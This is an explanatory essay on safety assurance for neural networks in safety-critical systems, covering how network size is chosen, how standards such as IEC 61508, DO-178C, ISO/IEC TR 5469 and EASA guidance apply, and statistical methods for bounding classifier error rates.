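# Safety assurance for neural networks whose adequate size is not known in advance

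## Neural networks as fitted functions, and what safety assurance means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks when nobody can write down the rule a task requires, as with finding a sign in a camera image, and sometimes when the rule exists but takes up too much memory. Safety assurance means justifying the belief that a system's risks are acceptable. One of several reasons this is hard for neural networks is that there is no established method for working out beforehand how many parameters a task needs, so whoever approves the system must accept a formula whose form and length its designers found by trial.

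An aircraft emergency braking system that Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses as an example contains both a formula of the ordinary kind and a fitted one. The system warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft as it nears a No Entry sign. Part of the design is school mechanics. An aircraft moving at speed v, with a pilot who reacts after a time t and brakes that give a deceleration a, stops within the distance

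d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Pai's figures are 15.43 metres per second, 3 seconds and 6 metres per second squared, which give 46.3 + 19.8 = 66.1 metres. An engineer can check this because each term has a physical meaning, and can work out how much an error in the assumed deceleration would change d. The sign detector in the same system is a neural network. No law of mechanics connects pixels with signs, and the network's formula is a very long expression in which hardly any single term means anything by itself. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design, but that the designer of a trained network usually cannot.

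### The formula and its parameters

The simplest network of practical interest has one hidden layer, meaning one row of calculating units (nodes) between input and output. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, write it as

F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N

Here x is the list of input numbers and N is the number of nodes. Node i multiplies each input by a weight (the list wᵢ), adds up the results together with an offset bᵢ, and passes the total through a fixed function φ, the activation function. The output is the sum of what the nodes produce, each multiplied by a further weight vᵢ. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. (Braband and Schäbe assume a bounded φ, which ReLU is not. This affects which approximation theorems apply, but not the arithmetic.)

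With ReLU, each node adds one bend to the function. A network with a single input x and two nodes, with weights 1 and −1 and no offsets, computes F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is exactly the absolute value of x. One node could not do this, because its output stays flat on one side of its bend. We can say that two nodes are enough and one is too few only because we already know the function.

Larger networks stack several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In a feed-forward network, values pass only from input to output, and none carry over from one calculation to the next. The number of layers, the number of nodes in each and the choice of φ make up the architecture.

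An engineer chooses the network's architecture, and training sets its parameters. The engineer also picks a loss, such as the mean squared difference, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a collection of examples. An algorithm starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss. Braband and Schäbe compare this to fitting a straight line through a cloud of points. I see no reason for a safety engineer to think of it differently, although a network has many more parameters than a line, which has two.

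In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 3 inputs (the distance to the other aircraft and two angles), three hidden layers of 100 ReLU nodes, and 5 outputs, one score for each piece of advice the pilot might receive.

| Step | Weights | Offsets | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
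| Inputs to first hidden layer | 3 × 100 = 300 | 100 | 400 |
| First to second hidden layer | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Second to third hidden layer | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Third hidden layer to outputs | 100 × 5 = 500 | 5 | 505 |
| Total | 20,800 | 305 | 21,105 |

The system uses 40 of these networks. At four bytes per parameter, they occupy 3.22 MiB, as Christensen and colleagues report.

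The task fixed the 3 inputs and 5 outputs, but not the three hidden layers or the 100 nodes in each. Christensen and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5 and 7 hidden layers with 25 to 200 nodes in each, which gave networks of 880 to 243,005 parameters, and kept a configuration that did well. Engineers can choose quite different sizes for much the same task. For the vertical version of the collision-avoidance task, the networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) have six hidden layers of 45 nodes, or about 11,000 parameters, while Christensen and colleagues chose five layers of 100, or 41,809 parameters.

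### Representation, training and new inputs

Suppose that a trained network gives too many wrong answers. Its designer might respond by making it larger, by training it again or by collecting more examples, and the right response depends on which of three questions has the answer "no":

- Can a network of this size represent the target function, that is, the correct mapping from inputs to outputs?
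- Did training find good parameters?
- Does the result hold on new inputs?

Representation is the question of whether an architecture has some parameter setting that would bring the network close enough to the target function, whether or not anyone finds that setting. A parameter count is adequate if some setting keeps the error within what the safety argument allows. Approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any function in a wide class, but the target function is often unknown, and then the required size is unknown too.

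The trials by Christensen and colleagues show that training can fail even when a network is able to represent a good solution. A ReLU network with seven layers of 100 nodes can exactly copy any three-layer network of the same width, since the extra layers can pass their inputs through unchanged. Yet the typical share of wrong answers rose once the networks had more than five hidden layers. The extra errors must have come from training, and Christensen and colleagues suggest that good parameters become harder to find as depth grows. Adding width beyond 50 to 100 nodes per layer barely improved the typical result and mostly made repeated training runs vary more. A poor result at a given size is therefore weak evidence that the size is inadequate.

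New inputs raise a different problem, because a network can match every training example and still be wrong between them. How much this matters depends on the application. Once the system rounds distances and angles to a fixed grid, each collision-avoidance network has only 53,792 possible inputs, and Christensen and colleagues trained on all of them. They describe the task as compressing a known table. The sign detector has no such table, and almost every image it receives in service will be new.

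A low loss after training is not enough to show that a network is safe. Braband and Schäbe illustrate this with four small data sets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four yield the same fitted line and the same summary statistics to at least two decimal places. In one set a straight line is plainly the wrong shape, in another a single outlier distorts the fit, and in another the line depends on one badly placed point. The choice of loss also needs justification, because a loss that counts all mistakes equally gives a missed sign no more weight than a needless warning.

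### Hazards, failures and correct behaviour

Safety engineers start from what can go wrong in the world and work back to the component. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, sets out the vocabulary of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. A safe system may therefore fail sometimes, if its failures are rare enough given the harm they could cause. Following European law, Fowler defines safety assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence in acceptable safety. Fowler adds that most of this confidence comes from the results of those actions, not from carrying them out.

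A failure is always a failure to perform a specific function. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve that fails if it takes longer than 15 seconds to close. The failure is dangerous if the valve does not close when needed, and safe if it closes for no reason, which interrupts production but does not endanger anyone.

IEC 61508 also divides failures by cause, a distinction that is important for networks. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. Engineers can estimate how often these failures happen and fit a spare. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design, a procedure or a document. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, reproduces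 an ISO definition under which systematic failures occur with probability 1 once certain conditions hold. A second copy of the same faulty program gives no protection, because both copies fail under the same conditions.

Khlaaf (2023) stresses in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software failures are systematic. A neural network's wrong answers are systematic too. If a sign detector misses a particular image, it will miss an identical image again.

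Judging an answer wrong requires a specification, which states precisely which outputs are correct or acceptable for each input. In Fowler's example of a pedestrian crossing, one requirement is that the "go" signals for pedestrians and vehicles must never show at the same time. This does not determine everything the crossing does, but an engineer can check any design against it. For the collision-avoidance networks, the specification is the original table. For the sign detector, "report a No Entry sign when there is one" is clear to a person, but nobody can translate it into a rule about pixels. In practice, a collection of labelled images stands in for the rule, and it covers only those images.

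The operating domain is the set of inputs and conditions in which the system is permitted to work. Aviation documents usually call this the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) places its definition at the centre of the guidelines that the European aviation regulator is developing. For the collision-avoidance networks, the domain fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and speed is not among the three inputs. If a much faster aircraft approached, the network would return the same advice as for a slow one at the same distance and angles, with no indication in the output that the network was outside its domain.

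Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that a system meeting that specification does what its users need in the real setting. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" more narrowly, to mean examples that help them choose between candidate networks. People confuse the two senses, but data that influenced the choice of a network cannot serve as independent evidence about it.

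### Why a network with fixed answers has a failure probability

A frozen network, one whose parameters no longer change, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. It may seem odd, then, to speak of the probability that it fails. Pai resolves this by locating the chance in the inputs. Some inputs occur more often than others, and the failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those inputs for which the network is wrong:

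P(failure) = Σ 1(x)·P(x), taken over all inputs x

where 1(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct.

If a network has 1,000 possible inputs, all equally common, and gives wrong answers to two of them, its failure probability is 0.002. If a change of season makes each of those two inputs turn up in 5% of cases, the failure probability rises to 0.1, even though the network is the same. Failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its pattern of use, and an estimate made under one pattern may be worthless under another.

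Writers differ in how they describe a network's errors. Braband and Schäbe treat them as random and assign them part of the failure budget that a standard allows for hardware. Their later article, *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022), still calls such systems non-deterministic, but it also observes that an error found in validation will recur with the same data, and probably with similar data, and that one could regard this as a systematic error. Khlaaf objects to carrying over techniques that assume random failures because they do not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. Pai's account seems the clearest of these, and it leaves room for Khlaaf's objection because the probability measures only how often the network will be wrong, not why.

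As an aircraft approaches a sign, the camera takes a series of very similar images. If the network misses the sign in one image, it is more likely to miss it in the next, so twelve images do not give it twelve independent chances to detect the sign. Pai assumes independent chances when setting the detector's requirements, but warns that engineers cannot make the same assumption when verifying that the detector meets them.

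### Networks that keep learning

All of this assumes that the network stays frozen after approval. Braband and Schäbe limit their 2022 analysis to such networks and call the problem "far more complicated" for systems that keep learning in operation. The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. According to its roadmap, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, engineers can assure the safety of learned AI as part of design and validation. The FAA warns, in a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, that learning AI may adapt in ways that worsen its performance and weaken its original safety profile.

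Each change to the parameters produces a different function, and test results or proofs for the old function may not hold for the new one. A network that updates itself every hour would need new evidence every hour, or a proof that no permitted update could make it unsafe. Offline retraining raises the same problem, but less severely, because engineers can examine the new version before it enters service.

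## What safety standards ask for and where a neural network does not fit

What engineers must show before a network enters service depends on their industry's safety standard. IEC 61508 covers industrial control and protection systems, and DO-178C covers airborne software. Both assume that people first write down what the software must do and then write code that meets each requirement. Training replaces the second step and often the first as well. Standards bodies and regulators have been writing guidance for trained networks, but much of it was still in draft in early December 2026, and none of it gives a method for calculating how many parameters a task needs.

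### Safety integrity levels

In IEC 61508, a safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, such as closing a shutdown valve. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. The limit is an average probability of failure on demand if the function has to act no more than once a year, and a frequency of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

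| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is about one in 11 years, and 10⁻⁸ is about one in 11,000 years. The lower limits of the SIL 4 bands are also the lowest targets a designer may set for a single system. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the part of the standard that governs software, these limits reflect what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems.

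Engineers derive the safety integrity level (SIL) from the risk. Suppose a plant gets into a dangerous condition once in ten years, and an accident once in 5,000 years would be tolerable. The protection may then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which lies in the SIL 2 band. A network that is wrong on two of 1,000 equally common inputs has the same failure probability, but that does not make it a SIL 2 network, because the figure depends on the pattern of use and assessors applying IEC 61508 do not normally judge software by its failure rate.

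### Why IEC 61508 grades methods for software

Hardware engineers can add up the failure rates of their components and compare the total with the table. Software faults are systematic, and the IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers may nevertheless claim that a safety function achieves its target if they meet all the standard's requirements. In effect, the software then contributes nothing to the calculated failure rate.

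The reasoning behind this convention is that software faults begin as human mistakes in the specification, design or code. Careful methods prevent most of these mistakes and catch most of the others, and what remains should be negligible. The standard therefore lists methods and how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. For example, the second edition (2010) recommends tests that execute every statement of the program at SIL 1 and highly recommends them from SIL 2 upwards.

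This reasoning fails for a trained network even if everybody does their work perfectly. The code may be correct, the labels on the examples may all be right, and training may run as planned. The network can still give wrong answers to 0.2% of its inputs, because training lowers the average error but rarely brings it to zero. Complying with every prescribed method is therefore no evidence that wrong answers are negligible. The safety argument must account for the 0.2%, but the usual calculation for software has no term for it.

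Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot deal with software whose internal structure nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation could in theory replace them, but Ladkin describes it as controversial for safety-related software.

In the second edition, Table A.2 of the software part lists techniques for designing a program's overall structure, including "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Another part of the standard describes an AI component that works alongside a safety system, forecasts or corrects faults while the system is running, and uses rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. Such a component is closer to the expert systems of earlier decades than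 to a neural network that performs the safety function itself.

A developer who wants to use a technique marked "not recommended" has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement, so Table A.2 is not a general ban on neural networks. The greater obstacle is that the methods the standard does recommend assume a program that people designed.

### Traceability and coverage in DO-178C

DO-178C makes this assumption more explicit. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the source code. They must keep records that trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it.

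Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests execute, which is called structural coverage. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, and level A also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. If tests of all the requirements leave some code unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. Coverage is informative because the structure of the code corresponds to the structure of the requirements.

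A very small network shows how the first link, traceability, can break. Take the absolute value function, with two requirements: return x when x is positive, and return −x when x is negative. In the network F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each requirement has its own node. But training could just as well arrive at

F(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10

which gives the same answers for every x from −10 upwards. For x = 5 it gives 10 − 15 + 10 = 5, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 7 + 10 = 3. Here the requirement for positive inputs depends on both nodes. If an engineer changes the weight of the second node from −1 to −1.1, the answer for −3 falls from 3 to 2.3, and the answer for 5 falls from 5 to 3.5. No change to that weight affects only one of the requirements.

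An engineer can work out what a network with two nodes is doing, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements in a collision-avoidance network with 21,105 parameters. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this as a gap in current certification, since the machine develops the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to functional needs.

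Coverage fails in a different way, because full coverage is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network needs perhaps a dozen lines. It loops over the layers, the nodes and the inputs to each node, multiplies and adds, and replaces a negative total with zero. A single input makes it execute every line. In a network with 300 ReLU nodes, that input also makes it check 300 times whether a total is negative, and in practice both outcomes will occur. One or two tests can therefore satisfy the coverage criteria for this code, including those for level A.

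The same tests would give the same coverage if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers or made the network much larger. Coverage is therefore no harder to achieve as the network grows, but only because it does not measure anything about the parameters.

A more demanding measure would count the different combinations of active and inactive nodes. A network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and computes a different linear formula in each. A collision-avoidance network has few enough possible inputs that engineers could test every combination it can produce, but they could not do this for a network that takes camera images.

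DO-178C allows for "parameter data items", files of values that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. A neural network's weights might be treated as such data, but to verify the file, engineers must know what the values should be. They can know this for the deceleration of an aircraft's brakes, but not for a weight in the second hidden layer.

The standards for road and rail follow the same pattern, so replacing one standard with another does not remove the problem. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D and recommends stricter forms of structural coverage for higher grades. EN 50129, for railway signalling, combines hourly failure targets with prescribed measures against systematic faults.

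### ISO/IEC TR 5469: classifying the use and the technology

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, is the main attempt to connect IEC 61508 with machine learning. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It proposes classifying each application in two ways, by how the system uses the AI and by how far existing methods can deal with the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, sets out the usage levels as follows.

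| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, for example for diagnosis; cannot make automated decisions |
| B1 | A development tool only; the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | A development tool only; the resulting function cannot make automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
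| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, so that it has no effect |

The technology falls into one of three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II requires additional methods, which developers can identify, to reduce the risk sufficiently. No suitable methods are known for Class III. A single component can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that run a network may belong to Class I, while the trained network is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

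The number of parameters affects this classification only indirectly. A simple linear function with a few parameters that an engineer has set by hand can be Class I, and so can a function with learned parameters if people can analyse and verify them afterwards. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the parameters of neural networks are often too complex for that. No fixed number of parameters separates the classes, and a network's class depends on what the developer can show about that particular network.

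On verification, TR 5469 describes the same difficulties in general terms. The choice of training data replaces a written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. If engineers add images of snow-covered signs to reduce one risk, they cannot be certain how the images will affect the trained network, which may become worse at recognizing signs at night. In conventional software, engineers can usually design and test protections against each risk separately.

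TR 5469's only advice on size is that developers should generate several models of different sizes and use smaller ones as long as they meet the other objectives, because "large models lead to excess sensitivity". This is sensible, but it amounts to trial and error with a preference for smaller models. TR 5469 gives no figure for "large" and no way to choose a starting size in advance. The variation between training runs that Christensen and colleagues saw in wide networks only loosely supports the claim about sensitivity, because it is different from reacting too strongly to small changes in an input. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods for assessing sensitivity to such changes.

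The advice on test data is similar. The amount of test data should depend on the intended reduction in risk, how much data training needed and the complexity of the operating domain, but the parameter count is not among the listed factors.

TR 5469 is a technical report that contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Ladkin points out that the lack of requirements matters less outside the standards bodies, since courts may treat even a purely informative document as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

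### TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's notice for Part 1, describes requirements on processes, methods and architectures for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all AI technologies and includes specific details on machine learning. The series is not finished, and Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

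The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along but also unpublished. According to IEC's 2026 notice for the software part, voting closed on 13 November 2026 and the document is still in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page. Until the new edition is published, the 2010 edition applies, including its entry on AI fault correction.

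The new edition is unlikely to settle the status of neural networks. The IEC draft addresses AI only through references in its scope to external guidance, and IEC reports much the same for the part on general requirements. The edition will have a separate annex on "data driven systems", but the annex's headings concern systems that users configure through data, not networks that learn from data.

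A draft of IEC 61508 that BSI put out for comment uses the technology classes of TR 5469 to define its scope. The standard would apply to Class I software by itself and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. If this wording survives, a network could, for the first time, have an explicit route to compliance with IEC 61508, though the substance of that route would be in TS 22440, which is still a draft. The position of Class III is less clear, because the IEC draft of the software part also includes it in the scope, even though TR 5469 defines it as technology for which no adequate methods exist.

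### Ladkin's objection: adaptive controllers

TR 5469 splits an AI component into generic machinery and learned content. The machinery resembles a software library, contains little knowledge of the application, and can often be assessed under IEC 61508 like any other code. The new problems arise in the learned content.

Ladkin argues that this picture does not fit adaptive controllers, such as those NASA flew to keep damaged aircraft under control. The wording Ladkin quotes separates the learned content, called a "model", from the "algorithm" that queries it, for example to make a prediction. An adaptive controller has no such division. Its neural network receives a description of the aircraft and its surroundings and issues commands to the control surfaces or engines. The controller embodies the application's goals, whereas the quoted "algorithm" is supposed to contain little information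 about them. A wrong command can also directly cause harm. If the controller counts as the "algorithm", existing principles are plainly not enough to assure its safety.

The published text of TR 5469 uses different terms, dividing the component into a "model" and its "parameters". This division answers part of the objection. A neural network in a controller also consists of code and parameters, so engineers can assess the code conventionally and concentrate on the parameters.

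Ladkin's conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. The classification table in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows learning only during development at usage levels A1 to C. It allows learning in operation only at level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. No usage level therefore covers a controller that adjusts its parameters in flight and commands the aircraft.

Instead of the split, Ladkin proposes judging a component by how precisely its subject matter allows definite answers to questions, how accurate it is, and whether it can justify an answer on request with a chain of reasoning. For an adaptive controller, the safety requirement would be accuracy on all inputs in its operating domain. This makes clear what an assessor needs to know, but leaves open how to establish it.

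### Road vehicles and aviation

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard but can contain requirements, and it includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. It leaves the size of a network to the developer, who has to justify the design through the safety argument. A revision is under way, and ISO (2026) lists proposals from February for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements.

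In aviation, the most detailed official text is the Concept Paper from EASA, the European regulator. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still apply it in individual cases by referring to it in a Certification Review Item, which records what a particular applicant has to show.

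Issue 2 addresses model size through the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a model is too simple for its task. Variance is how much the result depends on the particular training examples. In the classical account, adding parameters reduces bias and increases variance. EASA lists this trade-off among the main challenges of machine learning and expects applicants to account for it when they select a type of model. Under a separate objective, applicants should provide bounds on the generalisation gap. These provisions do not set a number of parameters, but they oblige applicants to give reasons for their choice. How applicants do so is largely up to them because, as Werner and colleagues note, no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

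EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds symbolic AI, operations with no human present, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It was still a proposal in September.

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from 10 November 2025, is not yet binding but is the document most likely to lead to binding rules. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The same paper suggests questions for regulators to put to applicants. These cover how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and whether the model performs well enough, generalises and is robust, but not how the applicant arrived at the model's size.

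Industry is writing its own standard, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In an August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target of June 2026. That date has passed, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

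The first issue of the standard from SAE International and EUROCAE will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and stay fixed afterwards. It will go no higher than assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The two organisations intend to set requirements on performance, data quality and the development process. They describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This differs considerably from DO-178C, because it accepts from the outset that the finished component will sometimes be wrong. The cap at level C suggests that the committee is not yet prepared to rely on this approach for more critical functions.

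### Are new standards necessary?

The committee argues that a new standard is needed because engineers cannot produce the kinds of evidence for neural networks that approval used to depend on. Requirements cannot be traced to individual weights, and complete coverage is uninformative. Developers could instead provide evidence about the data, performance within a defined operating domain, and robustness.

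Braband and Schäbe, by contrast, think the existing standards can be used. They argue that assessors can examine a network as a statistical model, count its wrong answers towards the allowed rate of random failures, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. If a SIL 2 function is allowed 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and its hardware accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁷, then 6 × 10⁻⁷ remains for the network. The calculation could then include the 0.2% of wrong answers. This works only if someone finds a sound model of the data, because otherwise the network's failure rate can't be justified.

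TR 5469 contains nearly the same condition. According to the ISO/IEC text, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements when a known scientific relationship underlies the function, but this is hard when no scientific model exists. The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and the practical question is how often the condition holds. The collision-avoidance networks, with their complete table, come close to meeting it. For the sign detector, nobody has a model of all the images it may receive and how often each will occur.

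A new standard would not supply that model, but it could settle how many images a developer must test, under which conditions, and what error rate is acceptable for which use. Applicants must now negotiate these points with the regulator case by case. Braband and Schäbe's proposal has the advantage of showing what is missing, because a developer who cannot justify the error rate cannot complete the calculation. Under a process-based standard, the same developer could meet every listed objective without knowing how often the network will be wrong.

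## Bounding the error of a known formula, and why the method fails for a network

Braband and Schäbe's proposal requires a developer to justify an error rate for the trained component. Their 2020 paper does this for a classifier simple enough to analyse completely. They call it an academic example because they assume its mathematical model is true, which an engineer would have to justify in practice. Given that assumption, a modest number of measurements is enough to calculate an upper limit on the error. The method fails for a neural network because it requires knowing the formula and how many parameters it has.

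### A threshold between two classes

The classifier sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", by a single measured value X. It answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z and "right" if X is larger. Within each class the measurements follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose shape depends only on its mean m and its spread σ (the standard deviation). Suppose that the dangerous mistake is to call a left object "right". Its probability is

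α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where m and σ belong to the left class, and Φ(u) is the probability that a normally distributed value with mean 0 and spread 1 is no larger than u. With a mean of −2, a spread of 1 and a threshold of 0, the threshold lies two spreads above the mean, and α = 1 − Φ(2) = 0.023.

In practice nobody knows m and σ exactly. An engineer estimates them from n measured left objects, and the estimates may err in the dangerous direction. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with its least favourable confidence limit, a value calculated so that the true parameter lies beyond it with a probability of only γ. For the left class, the unfavourable limits are a higher mean, which is closer to the threshold, and a larger spread:

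highest mean = (estimated mean) + t·s/√n

largest spread = s·√((n − 1)/c)

Here s is the estimated spread, and t and c come from statistical tables. A value from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds t with probability γ, and a value from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below c with probability γ. For the opposite mistake, the unfavourable limits are a lower right mean and a larger right spread. (The paper's text gives these directions correctly, but its printed formulas for the two means have the signs reversed. In the example below, that would halve the result for 50 samples.)

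The engineer then puts both limits into the formula for α. If both limits hold, the true error is at most the resulting α. Each limit fails with probability γ, and in the worst case the classifier would then always be wrong, so the total probability of a dangerous mistake is at most α + 2γ. Braband and Schäbe point out that treating γ as a probability about the true parameter is a Bayesian reading. It needs a suitable prior, an assumption about how plausible each parameter value was before the data came in.

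A SIL 1 function may fail on demand with a probability of at most 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of this to the hardware, which leaves α + 2γ ≤ 0.05 for the software, and they suggest α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. The table shows the results for this γ at different sample sizes, assuming that every sample gives an estimated mean of −2 and an estimated spread of 1.

| Samples | Highest mean | Largest spread | α | α + 2γ |
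|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.67 | 1.29 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| 200 | −1.84 | 1.13 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1.05 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| 18,000 | −1.98 | 1.01 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

With 50 samples, the bound is about five times the original estimate of 0.023 and exceeds the limit for the whole safety function. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 18,000 samples, mainly because the permitted α of 0.025 is barely above the original estimate. A different split, with γ = 0.001, allows α to rise to 0.048 and requires only about 450 samples.

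### How much the normal distribution contributes

The method looks even better at SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001 and the software's share is half of that, 0.00005. Suppose the left mean is −5, so the threshold lies five spreads away. If the engineer splits the software's share between α and γ in the same proportions as before, 400 samples are enough. Testing the classifier as a black box would take about 60,000 error-free trials, by the rule that Braband and Schäbe give for 95% confidence.

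The engineer needs so few samples only because the measurements are assumed to follow a normal distribution. A dangerous mistake requires a measurement five standard deviations from the mean, and an engineer with 400 samples would expect to see none even four standard deviations away. The engineer uses the samples to estimate the position and width of the bell curve, then uses the formula to calculate the rest, including the tail where the mistakes occur.

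Without the formula, one could still apply Cantelli's inequality. If a distribution has a known mean and spread but an unknown shape, the share of its values k or more spreads above the mean can be as large as 1/(1 + k²). For k = 5 this is 3.8%, compared with 3 in 10 million for the normal distribution. For the original example, with k = 2, it is 20% instead of 2.3%, so even perfect knowledge of the mean and spread would not support a SIL 1 claim if the shape were unknown.

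Confidence limits do not help with this, because they cover errors in the parameters and not errors in the form. Anscombe's data sets, which all produce the same fitted line, make the point well. The first two have the same eleven x values, from 4 to 14. In both, the fitted line is y = 3 + 0.5x and accounts for 67% of the variation in y. The standard error of the slope is 0.118 in both, so the confidence limits for the slope also agree. But the points of the first set scatter around the line, while those of the second lie almost exactly on the curve

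y = −6.00 + 2.78x − 0.127x²

At x = 20, the line gives 13 and the curve gives about −1. Collecting more data like the second set would narrow the confidence limits around a line that is still wrong. Braband and Schäbe conclude that if the model is wrong, neither better data nor longer training will make it fit well.

Anyone who plots the second set will see the curve. Data with thousands of inputs cannot be plotted this way, so an engineer may have only the summary statistics to rely on.

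### Extending the method to a classifier's score

Many classifiers take more than one input but reduce them to a single score, which they compare with a threshold. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) applies the same idea to that score. The method assumes that the score is normally distributed within each class, and makes no assumption about the inputs. It also allows separate values of γ for the mean and the spread, and searches for the pair that gives the smallest bound.

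They tried this on simulated data with a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset. With 200 test points from one class, the observed error rate was 0.030. The normal formula without confidence limits gave 0.027, and the bound was 0.073. In a second run, doubling the test points from 150 to 300 lowered the bound from 0.123 to 0.079.

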